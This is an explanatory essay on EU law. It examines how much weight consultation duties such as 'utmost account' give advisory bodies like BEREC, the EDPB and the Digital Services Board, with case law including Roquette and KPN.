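# How much weight consultation duties give advisory bodies in EU technology regulation, and what AI boards and scientific panels can expect

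## Advisory bodies and the authorities they advise

In European Union (EU) law, an advisory body gives opinions but does not take the final decision. That decision belongs to an authority, which may be a national regulator or an EU institution such as the European Commission, the EU's executive. The authority usually has a consultation duty, which requires it to ask for the advice, consider it, or both before deciding. Such duties appear in EU rules on telecoms, data protection and financial markets. Some only require the authority to ask for an opinion, while others come close to requiring it to follow the opinion.

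### Who applies EU technology law

EU institutions write most of the rules on technology, and national authorities apply most of them. Lawyers call this shared administration. For example, a small telecoms operator in Portugal that wants access to a larger rival's network applies to the Portuguese regulator, which decides under national law that implements EU rules. This arrangement leaves decisions to people who know the local market, but member states may apply the same rule differently. When EU legislators revised the telecoms rules, they noted in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2018/1971* (2018), or BEREC Regulation, "significant disparities" in regulatory practice that affect companies doing business in several countries.

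The Commission can sue a member state that breaks EU law, but lawsuits take years and work better for clear breaches than for differences of judgement. Legislators have therefore also created EU-level bodies where national authorities meet, agree on how to interpret the law and comment on one another's drafts.

### BEREC, the EDPB and ESMA

BEREC, the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications, has a governing board with one voting member from each member state, who must be the head or a senior member of the national telecoms regulator. Members may not take instructions from any government, and the Commission attends without a vote. Under the BEREC Regulation, the board normally decides by simple majority, but it generally needs two thirds of its members to adopt an opinion on a measure that a national regulator plans to impose on its market. Commission experts may not join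 the working groups that prepare those opinions, which makes sense because the opinions respond to objections the Commission has raised.

BEREC advises the national regulators, the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. It cannot bind any of them. A separate agency in Riga, the BEREC Office, provides its staff support.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has a similar membership. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, its members are the heads of the national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data. The Commission again attends without a vote. The EDPB advises the Commission and gives opinions on certain draft decisions of national authorities. Unlike BEREC, it also has a fallback power, meaning a power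 it can use if its advice fails. It can issue binding decisions, for instance when national authorities disagree over a cross-border case or when one of them does not follow an EDPB opinion on its draft.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) is a financial regulator whose work involves technology mainly through the EU's rules on crypto-assets. The heads of the national securities regulators hold the votes on its main board. ESMA advises the Commission, drafts technical standards for the Commission to adopt, and addresses guidelines to national regulators and financial firms. A national regulator must tell ESMA whether it will comply with a guideline and give reasons if not ("comply or explain"). ESMA also has binding powers. It supervises credit rating agencies directly, and Stanley's *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets* describes its emergency power to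 restrict short selling, the sale of borrowed securities in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. ESMA may use that power when something threatens the markets or financial stability and national authorities have not dealt with the threat or cannot.

The AI Act of 2024 adds the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Board advises the Commission. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The panel can also send the Office a qualified alert, a reasoned warning that a model may pose a risk across the Union.

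The national authorities that receive advice from BEREC, the EDPB and ESMA also supply the people who vote on it.

### Soft law and Article 288

Most of what these bodies issue is soft law, a name for EU recommendations, guidelines and opinions that do not bind but can still have legal or practical effects. The starting point is Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which the European Union (2012) publishes in consolidated form. It lists five kinds of act:

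- A regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state.
- A directive binds the member states to which it is addressed as to the result, and leaves them the choice of form and methods.
- A decision is binding in its entirety, though only on its addressees if it names any.
- Recommendations and opinions have no binding force.

Recommendations and opinions differ mostly in who starts the process. According to Max-EuP 2012's *Legal Instruments of the EU (Others)*, a body usually issues a recommendation on its own initiative and an opinion on someone else's. *Drafting EU Soft Law Instruments as Persuasive Governance Tools* counts more than 25 labels in use for EU soft law, few of which appear in the Treaties. Article 288 does not mention guidelines, which are BEREC's main product. The EU courts do not use the term "soft law" and instead sort acts into binding and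 non-binding ones.

An advisory body's opinion does not bind an authority, but the duty to consider it usually does, because that duty is set out in a regulation or directive. Under Article 4 of the BEREC Regulation, for example, national regulators and the Commission must take "utmost account" of BEREC's opinions and guidelines, the strongest wording in common use for non-binding advice. A regulator may lawfully reject an opinion for good reasons after studying it, but it breaks a binding rule if it never reads the opinion, even if its decision would have been the same.

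### Why legislators choose advice

Legislators usually justify advisory bodies by their expertise. National regulators know their own markets better than the Commission can know every member state's, so it makes sense to pool their knowledge and pass it to the Commission. Advisory bodies can also respond faster than legislators. The Commission proposed the current telecoms code in 2016, and the legislators adopted it in December 2018. BEREC then spent much of 2019 and 2020 writing several sets of detailed guidelines under it, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2026). During the Covid-19 pandemic, BEREC sent the Commission weekly reports on internet capacity, which required no new legislation.

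Expertise and speed explain why the EU wants such bodies, but not why they so often only advise, since an expert body could also make decisions quickly. The explanation lies with the member states, and telecoms provides the clearest record. From 2002 the Commission had a purely consultative group of national regulators. The European Commission (2007) proposed replacing this group with a European telecoms authority that would also absorb the EU's network security agency. The Council rejected the proposal. According to the European Parliament's *Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC) and the Office* (2009), the Council considered an agency neither necessary for the tasks nor proportionate to them. It wanted an advisory body without legal personality or money from the EU budget, whose opinions would nonetheless receive "utmost account", a phrase Parliament also favoured.

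The 2009 compromise was BEREC, with a small agency to support it. The Commission tried again in 2016, proposing to rebuild BEREC on the model of an EU agency, but Parliament and Council again kept the existing structure, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of BEREC and the BEREC Office* (2026). Simpson (2011), in *‘New’ governance in European Union policy making*, studied the negotiations behind the 2009 reform and found that non-binding instruments served mainly as a political compromise over how to divide power between the national and EU levels. On that reading, the two sides settled on "utmost account" at least partly because they could not agree on who should decide.

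EU law also limits how much power the institutions can delegate to an agency. The limit goes back to *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, about bodies that ran a financial scheme for the supply of scrap metal. As Simoncini (2025) explains in *Eroding Meroni*, the Court allowed delegation only of "clearly defined executive powers" that courts could review and that the delegating institution supervised. It ruled out any discretion wide enough to amount to making economic policy. In *Romano* (1981), the Court added that such a body could not adopt acts with the force of law. Advice does not run into these limits, because the institution that receives it still takes the decision.

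The limit on agencies' discretion is looser than it was. In 2014 the Court upheld ESMA's short-selling power against a challenge by the United Kingdom. It held that an agency may exercise some discretion if legislation fixes the criteria and conditions and courts can review the result. It also noted that the Treaties now expressly allow agencies to adopt acts of general application, and on that ground set *Romano* aside. The European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) argues that the judgment put much of the EU's existing reliance on specialised agencies on firmer legal ground. Simoncini goes further and describes a steady erosion of the doctrine, with reversals such as later litigation over a Spanish bank, in which the Court tied technical and discretionary choices together and placed responsibility for both with the Commission.

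Under *Meroni*, legislators still cannot give an agency open-ended policy choices, but that can hardly be the main reason BEREC only advises. The EDPB and ESMA both hold binding powers within defined limits, and legislators could presumably have drafted something similar for telecoms. The Council's stated objections in 2009 were based on proportionality and subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves.

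The argument reopened on 21 January 2026, when the Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act that would repeal the BEREC Regulation, according to the title of the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026). This time the regulators themselves objected. In its first assessment, BEREC (2026) criticised a shift of powers from national regulators to the Commission, and from BEREC to a new Office for Digital Networks, and asked for evidence that centralisation would improve the internal market. The proposal is some way from becoming law. Parliament's lead negotiator had only just published a draft report when Stecher (2026) responded to it in late October in *The Digital Networks Act’s Wrong Turn*. On 21 October the Council also agreed its position on simplifying data protection law, which is under revision too, according to the Council of the European Union's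 *Digital rulebook* (2026).

### Legal weight and influence

Suppose a national telecoms regulator plans to make its largest operator open its fibre network to competitors at a capped price. BEREC issues an opinion that the cap is badly designed. The regulator has spent two years on the plan and dislikes the opinion. Must it redraft the plan, reply to the opinion, or only read it? Can the Commission, a court or the operator enforce that duty? How often do regulators in this position refuse to follow the opinion?

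Legal weight is whatever a court will enforce, and it covers what the regulator must do and who can make it do so. Practical influence is the difference that the advice made to the decision, and how often regulators refuse advice bears on it. Advice can be influential with very little legal weight. Simoncini points out that agency guidelines are hard to ignore in practice, partly because their technical detail discourages departures, and partly because regulators risk their reputations when they must justify a departure or when the names of those that have not complied are published. In aviation, the extreme case, the legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Simoncini quotes, describes the EU aviation safety agency's specifications for aircraft products as rules that the industry regards as binding although they lack the force of law.

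Advice can also carry legal weight but have little influence. National regulators must take utmost account of BEREC's guidelines on co-investment, where operators share the cost of building new networks. European Commission staff found that the guidelines are very detailed on what to assess but do not settle how regulators will apply the criteria, so operators still could not tell how to design an offer. A regulator can follow such guidelines fully and still decide much as it would have without them. The staff attributed this gap in the guidelines to a search for consensus in BEREC, whose members prefer to accommodate national approaches even though the rules let them outvote one another.

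The Commission has wanted more central power in telecoms since 2007 and published this evaluation on the same day as its new proposal, so it is not a neutral judge. Its finding has some independent support, though. Consultants interviewed 57 people and organisations for the evaluation, and some national regulators were among those who complained that BEREC's output reconciles national practices instead of setting an EU position. The consultants also gave BEREC's guidelines 4 for completeness and 3 for effectiveness. The highest mark any of BEREC's work received was 5.

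An advisory body's influence is harder to establish than its legal weight, because agreement looks the same from outside whatever produced it. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, adopted a scheme to sell Banco Popular, then Spain's sixth-largest bank, to Banco Santander for one euro. The Commission approved it less than an hour later. Shareholders and creditors argued in court that the Commission had rubber-stamped the agency's decision, and the timing does suggest that the agency's view prevailed. But the Commission had taken part informally while the agency was preparing the scheme, and the EU's General Court relied on this when it held that the Commission had made an informed decision of its own. The quick approval is equally consistent with the Commission having already shaped the scheme and with it having simply accepted the agency's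 decision.

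## From "consult" to "utmost account": the degrees of consultation duty

Legislators use consultation duties to make an authority listen to others before it decides, while leaving the decision to the authority. They express these duties in a small set of phrases, from "after consulting" at the weak end to "utmost account" near the strong end. The Treaties define none of these phrases. What the duty requires depends largely on the steps attached to it, such as whether the authority must wait for the advice, reply to it or publish its reasons for rejecting it.

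### What each wording requires

"After consulting" means that the authority must ask before it decides and leave time for a reply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) governs how member states control the Commission's implementing acts, the binding measures by which it carries out EU legislation. Under Article 8(5), the Commission imposes provisional duties on dumped imports after consulting the member states. In extreme urgency it may act after only informing them, but it must then consult them within ten days. Article 8(5) does not oblige the Commission to respond to their views or publish anything.

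"Take into account" adds a duty to consider the substance of the views received. The 2022 Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, uses the phrase for joint investigations. The national regulator in charge, called a Digital Services Coordinator, must take into account the views of the other coordinators involved when it forms its preliminary position (Article 60(2)). It must also send them that position by a deadline, so they can see whether their views had any effect, but it need not explain why it rejected any of those views.

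Article 60(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation requires the authority leading a cross-border case to send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned and take "due account" of their views. On the ordinary meaning of "due", a comment's weight depends on its quality, so a well-argued point deserves more attention than a vague one. The lead authority does not have to reply to each comment separately, although a formal objection can take the case to the EDPB.

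An authority that must take "utmost account" of advice has to give it as much weight as it can without treating it as binding. In the advisory procedure under Article 4 of Regulation 182/2011, a committee of member state representatives gives its opinion on a Commission draft, voting by simple majority if necessary. The Commission then decides, taking the utmost account of the committee's discussions and opinion. The committee normally gets the draft at least 14 days before it meets. The European Commission (2013) describes the opinion as not legally binding, and Article 4 does not require the Commission to give reasons for departing from it.

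"Comply or explain" differs in that the authority is responding to guidance it did not request. Under Article 16 of ESMA's founding regulation, each national regulator has two months to say whether it will comply with an ESMA guideline and, if not, why. If a regulator does not comply, ESMA publishes that fact and may also publish the reasons.

Some advice is binding even though it is legally called an opinion. Regulation 182/2011 also contains an examination procedure, in which the member states' votes count as they do in the Council. If the committee votes against a draft, the Commission may not adopt it, but can submit an amended draft to the committee within two months or take the original to an appeal committee within one. If the committee votes in favour, the Commission must adopt the draft. If neither side reaches the required majority, the Commission may usually adopt it, but not on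 taxation, financial services or the protection of health and safety, and not if a simple majority of member states opposes it. Under an emergency exception for agricultural markets and the EU's financial interests, the Commission can act at once but must repeal the measure if the appeal committee then votes against it. None of this contradicts Article 288, because the regulation, not the opinion, binds the Commission.

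### Where "utmost account" comes from

The phrase "utmost account" entered general use in a dispute over how far member states should control the Commission. The *Council Decision of 13 July 1987* (Council of the European Communities, 1987) set out standard procedures for the committees that supervised the Commission's implementing work. Under Procedure I, the mildest, the Commission had to take the utmost account of the committee's opinion and tell the committee how it had done so.

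The European Parliament (1987) had asked for two procedures and complained that the Council was creating seven, counting variants. It also objected that the Council had made the rules stricter for the advisory procedure, which intruded least on the Commission, and had reduced the Commission's room for manoeuvre "if not legally then at least politically". The resolution does not identify the stricter rules, but they are probably the duties to take utmost account and to report back. If so, Parliament expected the duty to take utmost account to constrain the Commission mainly through politics.

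A 1999 decision, excerpted by EU Monitor, kept both duties. The European Commission (2016) reported that when the EU rewrote the system in 2011, it merged the other main procedures into the examination procedure and kept the advisory one. The 2011 rewrite also changed the duty to report back, which had covered the committee's opinion. Under Regulation 182/2011, the committee's chair, who comes from the Commission, must instead tell members how the discussions and their suggested amendments have affected the draft. Read literally, the current rule requires the Commission to explain itself while the committee is still negotiating but not after the vote.

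Article 14(5) of *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002) kept the older formula almost word for word for competition law. Before the Commission fines a cartel, for example, it must consult a committee of national competition authorities. It sends the committee a summary of the case, a list of the main documents and a preliminary draft decision at least 14 days before the meeting, or seven days for interim measures. It can shorten the notice if no member state objects. The committee gives a written opinion, with reasons if any member asks for them, and the Commission attaches it to the draft decision. The Commission must then tell the committee how it took the opinion into account. If the committee recommends publication, the Commission must publish the opinion without business secrets, but the regulation does not require it to publish its reply.

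The 1987 committees had advised the Commission, but from 2002 telecoms law applied the phrase to advice given to national authorities. A national regulator that planned to regulate its market had to take utmost account of comments from the Commission and from regulators in other member states. The BEREC Regulation uses the phrase for advice to both the Commission and national authorities. In electricity, a national regulator that certifies a grid operator as independent must take utmost account of the Commission's opinion, and the decision and opinion must be published together. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a national authority must take utmost account of the EDPB's opinion on its draft and say within two weeks whether it will change the draft.

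The most recent addition is in media law, where the European Media Freedom Act created a European Board for Media Services made up of national media regulators. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority, and the Commission attends without a vote. When a media merger is likely to affect the EU's internal market, the national regulator must consult the Board on its draft assessment and take utmost account of the Board's opinion. If the regulator does not follow the opinion, in whole or in part, it must send the Board and the Commission a reasoned justification (Article 22). The duty is softer in disputes between regulators and in cases where broadcasters from outside the EU threaten public security. National authorities must then "do their utmost to take into account" the Board's opinion, which is a duty to make an effort. This probably reflects member states' reluctance to accept more where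 security is involved.

### Who advises whom

Most recent laws require more of a national authority that rejects advice than of the Commission. Under the BEREC Regulation, national regulators and the Commission must both take utmost account of BEREC's output, but only national regulators must give reasons for a departure, and only when they depart from guidelines that BEREC issues under its general power to promote consistency. The regulation does not require reasons for departing from guidelines that legislation specifically requires BEREC to write, such as those on net neutrality.

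The Digital Services Act has a similar imbalance. Its Board, made up of the national coordinators, advises both its own members and the Commission. Coordinators must give reasons when they do not follow the Board's opinions, requests or recommendations (Article 63(2)). The Commission does not have to tell the Board why it disagrees. It supervises the largest platforms itself and must send the Board its preliminary findings in each case. The Board then has the same time to respond as the platform, which can be as little as 14 days. The Commission must take utmost account of the Board's views in its decision (Article 66(4)), and of the Board's opinion on a platform's plan to remedy certain breaches (Article 75).

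A reasonable argument supports this difference. The boards exist largely to stop 27 authorities from applying the same rule differently, and a national regulator that departs from a board's advice directly threatens that aim. The Commission is a single authority, so its departure from advice does not produce inconsistency between countries. But a mistaken Commission decision can affect the whole Union, and no higher regulator can correct it. The Commission also chairs the Digital Services Board, prepares its agenda and must consent to its rules of procedure, so the Board has limited independence from the institution it advises.

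The 1987 rules show that legislators can require the Commission to respond to advice when they want to. In that case, the member states' governments, acting in the Council, were protecting committees of their own representatives.

In *More than an advisory group*, Jaursch argues that the Digital Services Board matters more than its official label suggests, because the Commission cannot complete several procedures without it. For example, the Commission may adopt detailed rules on researchers' access to platform data only after consulting the Board. This mandatory step gives the Board a chance to be heard and perhaps some influence over timing, but the Commission can still reject everything the Board says.

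### What happens if the authority refuses

A fallback power can be a veto, a binding ruling or a right to take over the case, and it need not belong to the adviser. The EDPB has its own fallback power, but in telecoms the power belongs to the Commission, which can veto some national drafts after BEREC has given its opinion. BEREC therefore has to persuade the Commission as well as the national regulator.

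The Digital Services Act sets out such a procedure step by step. Suppose three national coordinators suspect that a platform with its main establishment in a fourth country is breaking the law:

1. At their request, the Board may ask the coordinator in that country to investigate and act.
2. That coordinator must take utmost account of the request. Within two months it must send the Board its assessment and explain any measures it has taken or plans to take.
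3. If it misses the deadline, or the Board disagrees with its response, the Board may refer the case to the Commission.
4. The Commission has two months to assess the case. If it finds the response inadequate, it asks the coordinator to review the matter.
5. The coordinator must then take the measures needed to ensure compliance, with utmost account of the Commission's views, and report back within two months.

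For a small platform, the procedure therefore ends with another duty to take utmost account, this time of the Commission's views. The Commission could still sue the member state, but that takes years. For a very large platform, the Commission can open its own proceedings, and the national coordinator then loses its powers over the case. This makes refusing to follow the Commission's views much riskier for the coordinator.

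Under the advisory procedure in Regulation 182/2011, the committee has no further power if the Commission does not follow its opinion. Parliament or the Council can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers under the relevant legislation, but neither can block the draft in this way. After an objection, the Commission must review the draft, taking account of their positions, and say whether it will keep, amend or withdraw it.

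The media merger rules have no fallback power either, and a case in Hungary showed a further gap. Wolters Kluwer's *When the EMFA Meets the EUMR* reports that the Hungarian Media Council declined to review Indamedia's purchase of Ringier Hungary, so there was no draft on which it had to consult the Media Board. The Board instead relied on a separate provision, which covers mergers that have had no national assessment, as Lacourt (2026) explains in *Media Board opinion on the acquisition of Ringier Hungary by Indamedia*. In April 2026 the Board found serious risks to media pluralism and inadequate safeguards in Hungarian law.

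Under Article 23, the Board must publish its opinion, but no national authority has to take account of it. An authority can thus avoid the duty to take utmost account of an opinion by never starting an assessment, although it may breach other parts of the Act. The Hungarian competition authority later opened its own investigation, but this does not prove that the opinion prompted it. The Media Board (2026) reports adopting its first merger opinions only in the first half of that year, so there is little record of how regulators respond.

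Legislators can also make advice a condition of using a power. Under Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission can order special measures from very large platforms in a crisis, but only if the Board recommends it. Jaursch notes that the original draft gave this power to the Commission alone and was changed after criticism. The Board can stop the Commission by withholding its recommendation, but it votes by simple majority within 48 hours of the chair's request, which leaves little time to question the Commission's account of the crisis.

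### Two hard comparisons

When a single law uses both "due account" and "utmost account", "utmost" probably means more than "due", because legislators presumably chose different words for a reason. The General Data Protection Regulation requires authorities to take "utmost account" of the EDPB's opinions, and also of a draft decision that a national authority submits after informing the lead authority of a case (Article 56(4)). It requires only "due account" of other authorities' comments on the lead authority's own draft. The difference is probably how good a reason the authority needs to depart from the advice.

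A regulator deciding whether to reject an opinion would nonetheless do well to check what can follow a refusal, because the wording of the duty doesn't settle this. Under the data protection rules, duties to take "due account" and "utmost account" can both lead to a binding EDPB ruling. In the advisory procedure, the Commission can take "utmost account" of an opinion, reject it and face no further step under the regulation.

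It is harder to compare a duty to give reasons with a duty to take utmost account that requires no reasons. Article 63(2) of the Digital Services Act is weaker than it first looks. Coordinators that do not follow the Board's advice must give their reasons either in their reports or in the decision itself, "as appropriate". Their annual reports are public, apart from confidential material, but a report may appear months after the decision. The paragraph also sets no standard for the reasons, so a coordinator can reject the advice on any ground it is willing to state.

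Even so, Article 63(2) probably constrains authorities more in practice than Article 66(4), which requires the Commission to take utmost account of the Board's views but not to explain itself. Unless those views become public, outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission considered and rejected them or ignored them. In court, Article 66(4) could be the stronger constraint, because "utmost account" gives a claimant a standard for challenging the decision, while a bare duty to give reasons mostly provides evidence.

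The media merger rules combine both duties. *Take EU media board's merger opinions into 'utmost account,' chair warns* (Ferrari, 2025) reports that Frédéric Bokobza, who chairs the Media Board's working group on media markets, thinks the Board's opinions could be used in court against regulators who diverge from them without justification. Bokobza has an interest in saying so, but the text of Article 22 supports the point. The rules are weak on publicity, since the regulator sends its justification only to the Board and the Commission.

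The table sets out what the legislation itself requires. Courts may demand reasons even where it is silent.

| Wording | Provision | Duty to answer | Publicity | Fallback power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After consulting | Regulation 182/2011, Art. 8(5) | None | None required | None |
| Take into account | Digital Services Act, Art. 60(2) | Must share its preliminary position, but need not explain departures | None required | Board can refer the case to the Commission |
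| Due account | General Data Protection Regulation, Art. 60(3) | No separate reply to comments | None required | Binding EDPB ruling after a formal objection |
| Do their utmost to take into account | European Media Freedom Act, Art. 17(2) | None | None required | None |
| Reasons for not following, with no set weight | Digital Services Act, Art. 63(2) | Reasons in a report or decision | Annual reports are public | Only in some procedures |
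| Utmost account | Regulation 182/2011, Art. 4(2) | Chair reports on discussions and amendments | Public register lists votes and drafts | None |
| Utmost account | Regulation 1/2003, Art. 14(5) | Commission tells the committee how it used the opinion | Opinion, if the committee recommends publication | None |
| Utmost account | Digital Services Act, Art. 66(4) | None | Main content of the final decision | None |
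| Utmost account | BEREC Regulation, Art. 4(4) | Reasons from national regulators, for some guidelines only | BEREC publishes its final opinions and guidelines | Commission veto over some national drafts |
| Utmost account | European Media Freedom Act, Art. 22(6) | Reasoned justification to the Board and the Commission | None required | None |
| Utmost account | General Data Protection Regulation, Art. 64(7) | Reply within two weeks | EDPB publishes its opinion | Binding EDPB ruling |
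| Comply or explain | ESMA's founding regulation, Art. 16 | Reply within two months, with reasons for non-compliance | ESMA publishes non-compliance and may publish the reasons | None for the guideline itself |
| Advice that binds | Regulation 182/2011, Art. 5 | Chair reports on discussions and amendments | Public register lists votes and drafts | Not needed, because a negative opinion blocks the act |

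## What courts require of an authority that receives advice

If the telecoms regulator in the earlier example adopts its fibre price cap despite BEREC's criticism, the operator or one of its competitors will probably sue. The court will ask whether the regulator sought BEREC's advice when it had to, and whether the reasons for the final decision deal with that advice. It will not simply ask whether BEREC was right, because the decision belongs to the regulator.

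The case starts in a national court because the regulator is a national authority. That court can ask the Court of Justice how to read EU law (a preliminary reference) and must then decide the case itself. Companies challenge decisions of the Commission or another EU institution in the General Court and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

### Advice leaves the decision with the authority

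An early ruling on "utmost account" concerned the Spanish mobile market. The Spanish regulator had concluded that Telefónica, Vodafone and Amena jointly dominated the market. *Kroes vraagt Spaanse mededingingsautoriteit om markt voor mobiele telefonie scherp te blijven* explains that this finding allowed the regulator to make them open their networks to virtual operators, which sell mobile service without a network of their own. EU telecoms law required the regulator to send its draft to the Commission, which replied with a letter of comments. Vodafone asked the General Court to annul that letter.

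The General Court dismissed Vodafone's action as inadmissible in December 2007, according to the report on that year's work by the CJEU, the EU's court system. The regulator had to take utmost account of the Commission's comments, but the decision remained its own, so the letter had no binding effect on Vodafone. The General Court (2019) reached the same result when VodafoneZiggo, a Dutch cable and mobile operator, challenged Commission comments on a Dutch plan to regulate the company. The Court of Justice upheld that order, finding that VodafoneZiggo had adequate judicial protection because it could challenge the regulator's final decision in a national court. *CJEU Case C-689/19 P / Judgment*, published by FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, reproduces the passage.

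The principle is much older than the telecoms rules. In *Rolf H Dittmeyer v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Waltershof* (1977), a dispute about the customs classification of fruit products, the Court of Justice accepted a committee's opinions as a valid aid to interpreting the tariff. But it said the opinions were not binding and might need to be checked to see whether they agreed with the tariff or altered its meaning.

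One objection is that the courts' distinction is too formal. The Commission can sue a member state and can veto some of a telecoms regulator's drafts, so its "comments" may settle the matter in practice. The courts do not deny this. They hold only that practical pressure is not a legal obligation, so a regulator cannot defend a bad decision by saying that the Commission forced it.

The Court of Justice has occasionally treated guidance as binding. In *IJssel-Vliet* (1996) it held that the Netherlands had to apply Commission guidelines when deciding on a subsidy for building a fishing vessel. But the Netherlands had accepted those guidelines, and the Treaty gives the Commission and the member states a specific duty to cooperate on state aid. *Where soft law meets CILFIT* (Cuyvers and van Dam, 2021) treats the case as a closed exception, because the Commission alone decides whether state aid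 is lawful and its guidelines set out how it will use that power. BEREC has no such power over access prices.

### Skipping a required consultation

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU courts can annul an act for infringing "an essential procedural requirement". In the leading case on consultation, the Council wanted to impose production quotas from July 1979 on isoglucose, a sweetener made from starch. The Treaty required the Council to consult the European Parliament first, and it asked for an opinion in March. In May, Parliament voted down its own draft opinion and sent the proposal back to committee. The Council adopted the quotas in June without waiting for the opinion.

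Roquette Frères, a French starch producer, challenged the regulation, and the Court of Justice annulled it in *Roquette Frères v Council* (1980). The Court held that asking for an opinion was not enough, because consultation requires Parliament to express its view. The Council argued that Parliament had caused the delay, but the Court pointed out that the Council had neither asked for the urgent procedure nor called for an extra session.

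If an authority always had to wait for advice, an adviser could block a decision by staying silent. The Court addressed this problem in 1995, in another case between Parliament and the Council. Parliament had agreed to treat a proposal on import tariffs as urgent, then closed its session without voting on it. The Court held that Parliament had failed in its own duty to cooperate and could not complain that the Council had gone ahead without its opinion. Most newer consultation duties set a deadline, which removes much of the problem.

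The authority may also have to consult again if it changes the substance of a proposal after receiving advice. In 1992, the Court annulled a regulation on road haulage because the Council had made such changes after Parliament gave its opinion, and Parliament had never commented on the text that the Council adopted.

*Roquette* is a limited precedent for expert bodies because the Court relied on the democratic principle that the peoples of Europe take part in making law through Parliament. That reasoning does not apply to a committee of officials or regulators, but the Court has protected the role of committees as well. In *Germany v Commission* (1998), the Commission had put a draft decision on construction products to a committee of member state representatives. It missed the deadline for sending Germany the German text and refused Germany's request to postpone the vote. The Court annulled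 the decision, treating the deadline as an essential procedural requirement because it gave national governments time to study a complex draft.

Courts do not annul a decision for every flaw in consultation, however. In *Distillers v Commission* (1980), a whisky producer complained that the competition committee had received incomplete papers before the Commission decided its case. The Court of Justice did not examine the complaint, because the company had never notified its price terms to the Commission and so could not have obtained an exemption whatever the committee thought. Three years later, in a case about hi-fi distributors, the Court held that giving the committee provisional minutes of a hearing would invalidate a decision only if the minutes misled it in a material respect. An authority therefore runs a far greater risk of annulment if it fails to consult at all than if it consults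 imperfectly.

For national regulators, the main ruling is *Vodafone v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), about what German mobile operators could charge for connecting calls. The German regulator had told the Commission and other regulators that it planned to make Vodafone's charges subject to its approval, but it did not consult them again before approving particular charges. The Court of Justice held that it had to consult them before each approval that could affect trade between member states. The German court had asked only about the duty to consult, so the Court did not say whether an approval given without consultation is void. National courts decide that under national procedural law, as long as their rules do not make the EU duty ineffective.

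### The Dutch call charges

The fullest explanation of what "utmost account" requires comes from a Dutch dispute over call termination. When a KPN customer calls a Vodafone customer, Vodafone delivers the call and charges KPN for it. Only Vodafone can deliver calls to its customers, and those customers have little reason to care what KPN pays, so regulators cap the charge.

In 2009 the Commission recommended a way to calculate the cap, which the industry calls "pure BULRIC" (bottom-up long-run incremental cost). The regulator models an efficient network and counts only the costs that the operator would avoid if it stopped delivering calls from other operators:

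charge per minute = (cost of the whole network − cost of the network without incoming calls from other operators) ÷ minutes of incoming calls from other operators

Suppose the network costs €400 million a year with incoming calls and €394 million without them, and carries a billion minutes of incoming calls a year. The cap is then 0.6 cents a minute. The operators preferred "BULRIC plus", which also assigns incoming calls a share of the general network costs that the operator would pay anyway. If that share is €12 million, the cap rises to 1.8 cents.

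The Dutch regulator imposed the pure method in July 2010. The operators appealed to the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, which annulled the decision in August 2011. According to *Het Hof van Justitie spreekt zich uit over de bindende werking* (van Dam, 2017), the Tribunal found that the pure method breached the Dutch telecoms act. It reasoned that the regulator had to take utmost account of the recommendation, but still had to depart from it when national law so required. The regulator issued a new decision in 2012 without the pure method.

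In August 2013 the regulator, by then called the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), returned to the pure method for the next three years. It argued that the situation in the EU had changed and that only this method would help the internal market. KPN, Vodafone, Ziggo and others appealed again, arguing that the method went further than necessary and so was not an "appropriate" obligation. This time, in January 2015, the Tribunal asked the Court of Justice whether a national court could depart from the recommendation, and whether it could require the regulator to show that the measure would achieve its aims.

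*The building of a Digital Single Market* (EU Law Analysis, 2016) reported that an Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, thought national courts should use "extreme caution" before departing from the recommendation. The Court ruled on 15 September 2016 in *Koninklijke Kpn And Others* (*KPN*). It noted that recommendations do not bind under Article 288, and that the telecoms directive expressly allowed a regulator to depart from the recommendation if it told the Commission and gave reasons. But the directive also required regulators to take utmost account of the recommendation. The Court concluded from this that a regulator must normally follow it. The regulator may depart only if the recommended model is not appropriate in the circumstances of the case, and it must give reasons.

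The Court set a similar test for national courts reviewing the regulator's decision, which may depart from the recommendation only if they consider that the facts of the case, in particular the specific features of the national market, require it. They may still check whether the measure is proportionate. But they may not make the regulator prove that the measure actually achieves its aims, as Telecompaper's *EU court bypasses European Commission on termination rates* reported.

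The Court confirmed that judges can depart from the Commission's recommendation, but only on narrow grounds, so that headline misleadingly presents the ruling as a defeat for the Commission. In 2011 the Tribunal had objected that the pure method went further than the statute allowed, which was an argument about the method rather than the Netherlands. Van Dam noticed that when the Tribunal referred the case in 2015, it named no feature of the Dutch market that might justify a departure, but Van Dam still found the outcome hard to predict.

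In 2017 the Tribunal accepted the pure method, according to Telecompaper's *Dutch operators lose appeal over termination rates method* (2017). The operators won only one point, that the regulator should have lowered the charges gradually. After the Tribunal's provisional ruling in 2013, the caps were 0.302 cents a minute for fixed calls and 1.861 cents for mobile calls. The regulator used the pure method to set them at 0.139 and 0.581 cents for the following period. The operators kept what they had earned in the meantime, because the earlier charges could not be corrected retroactively.

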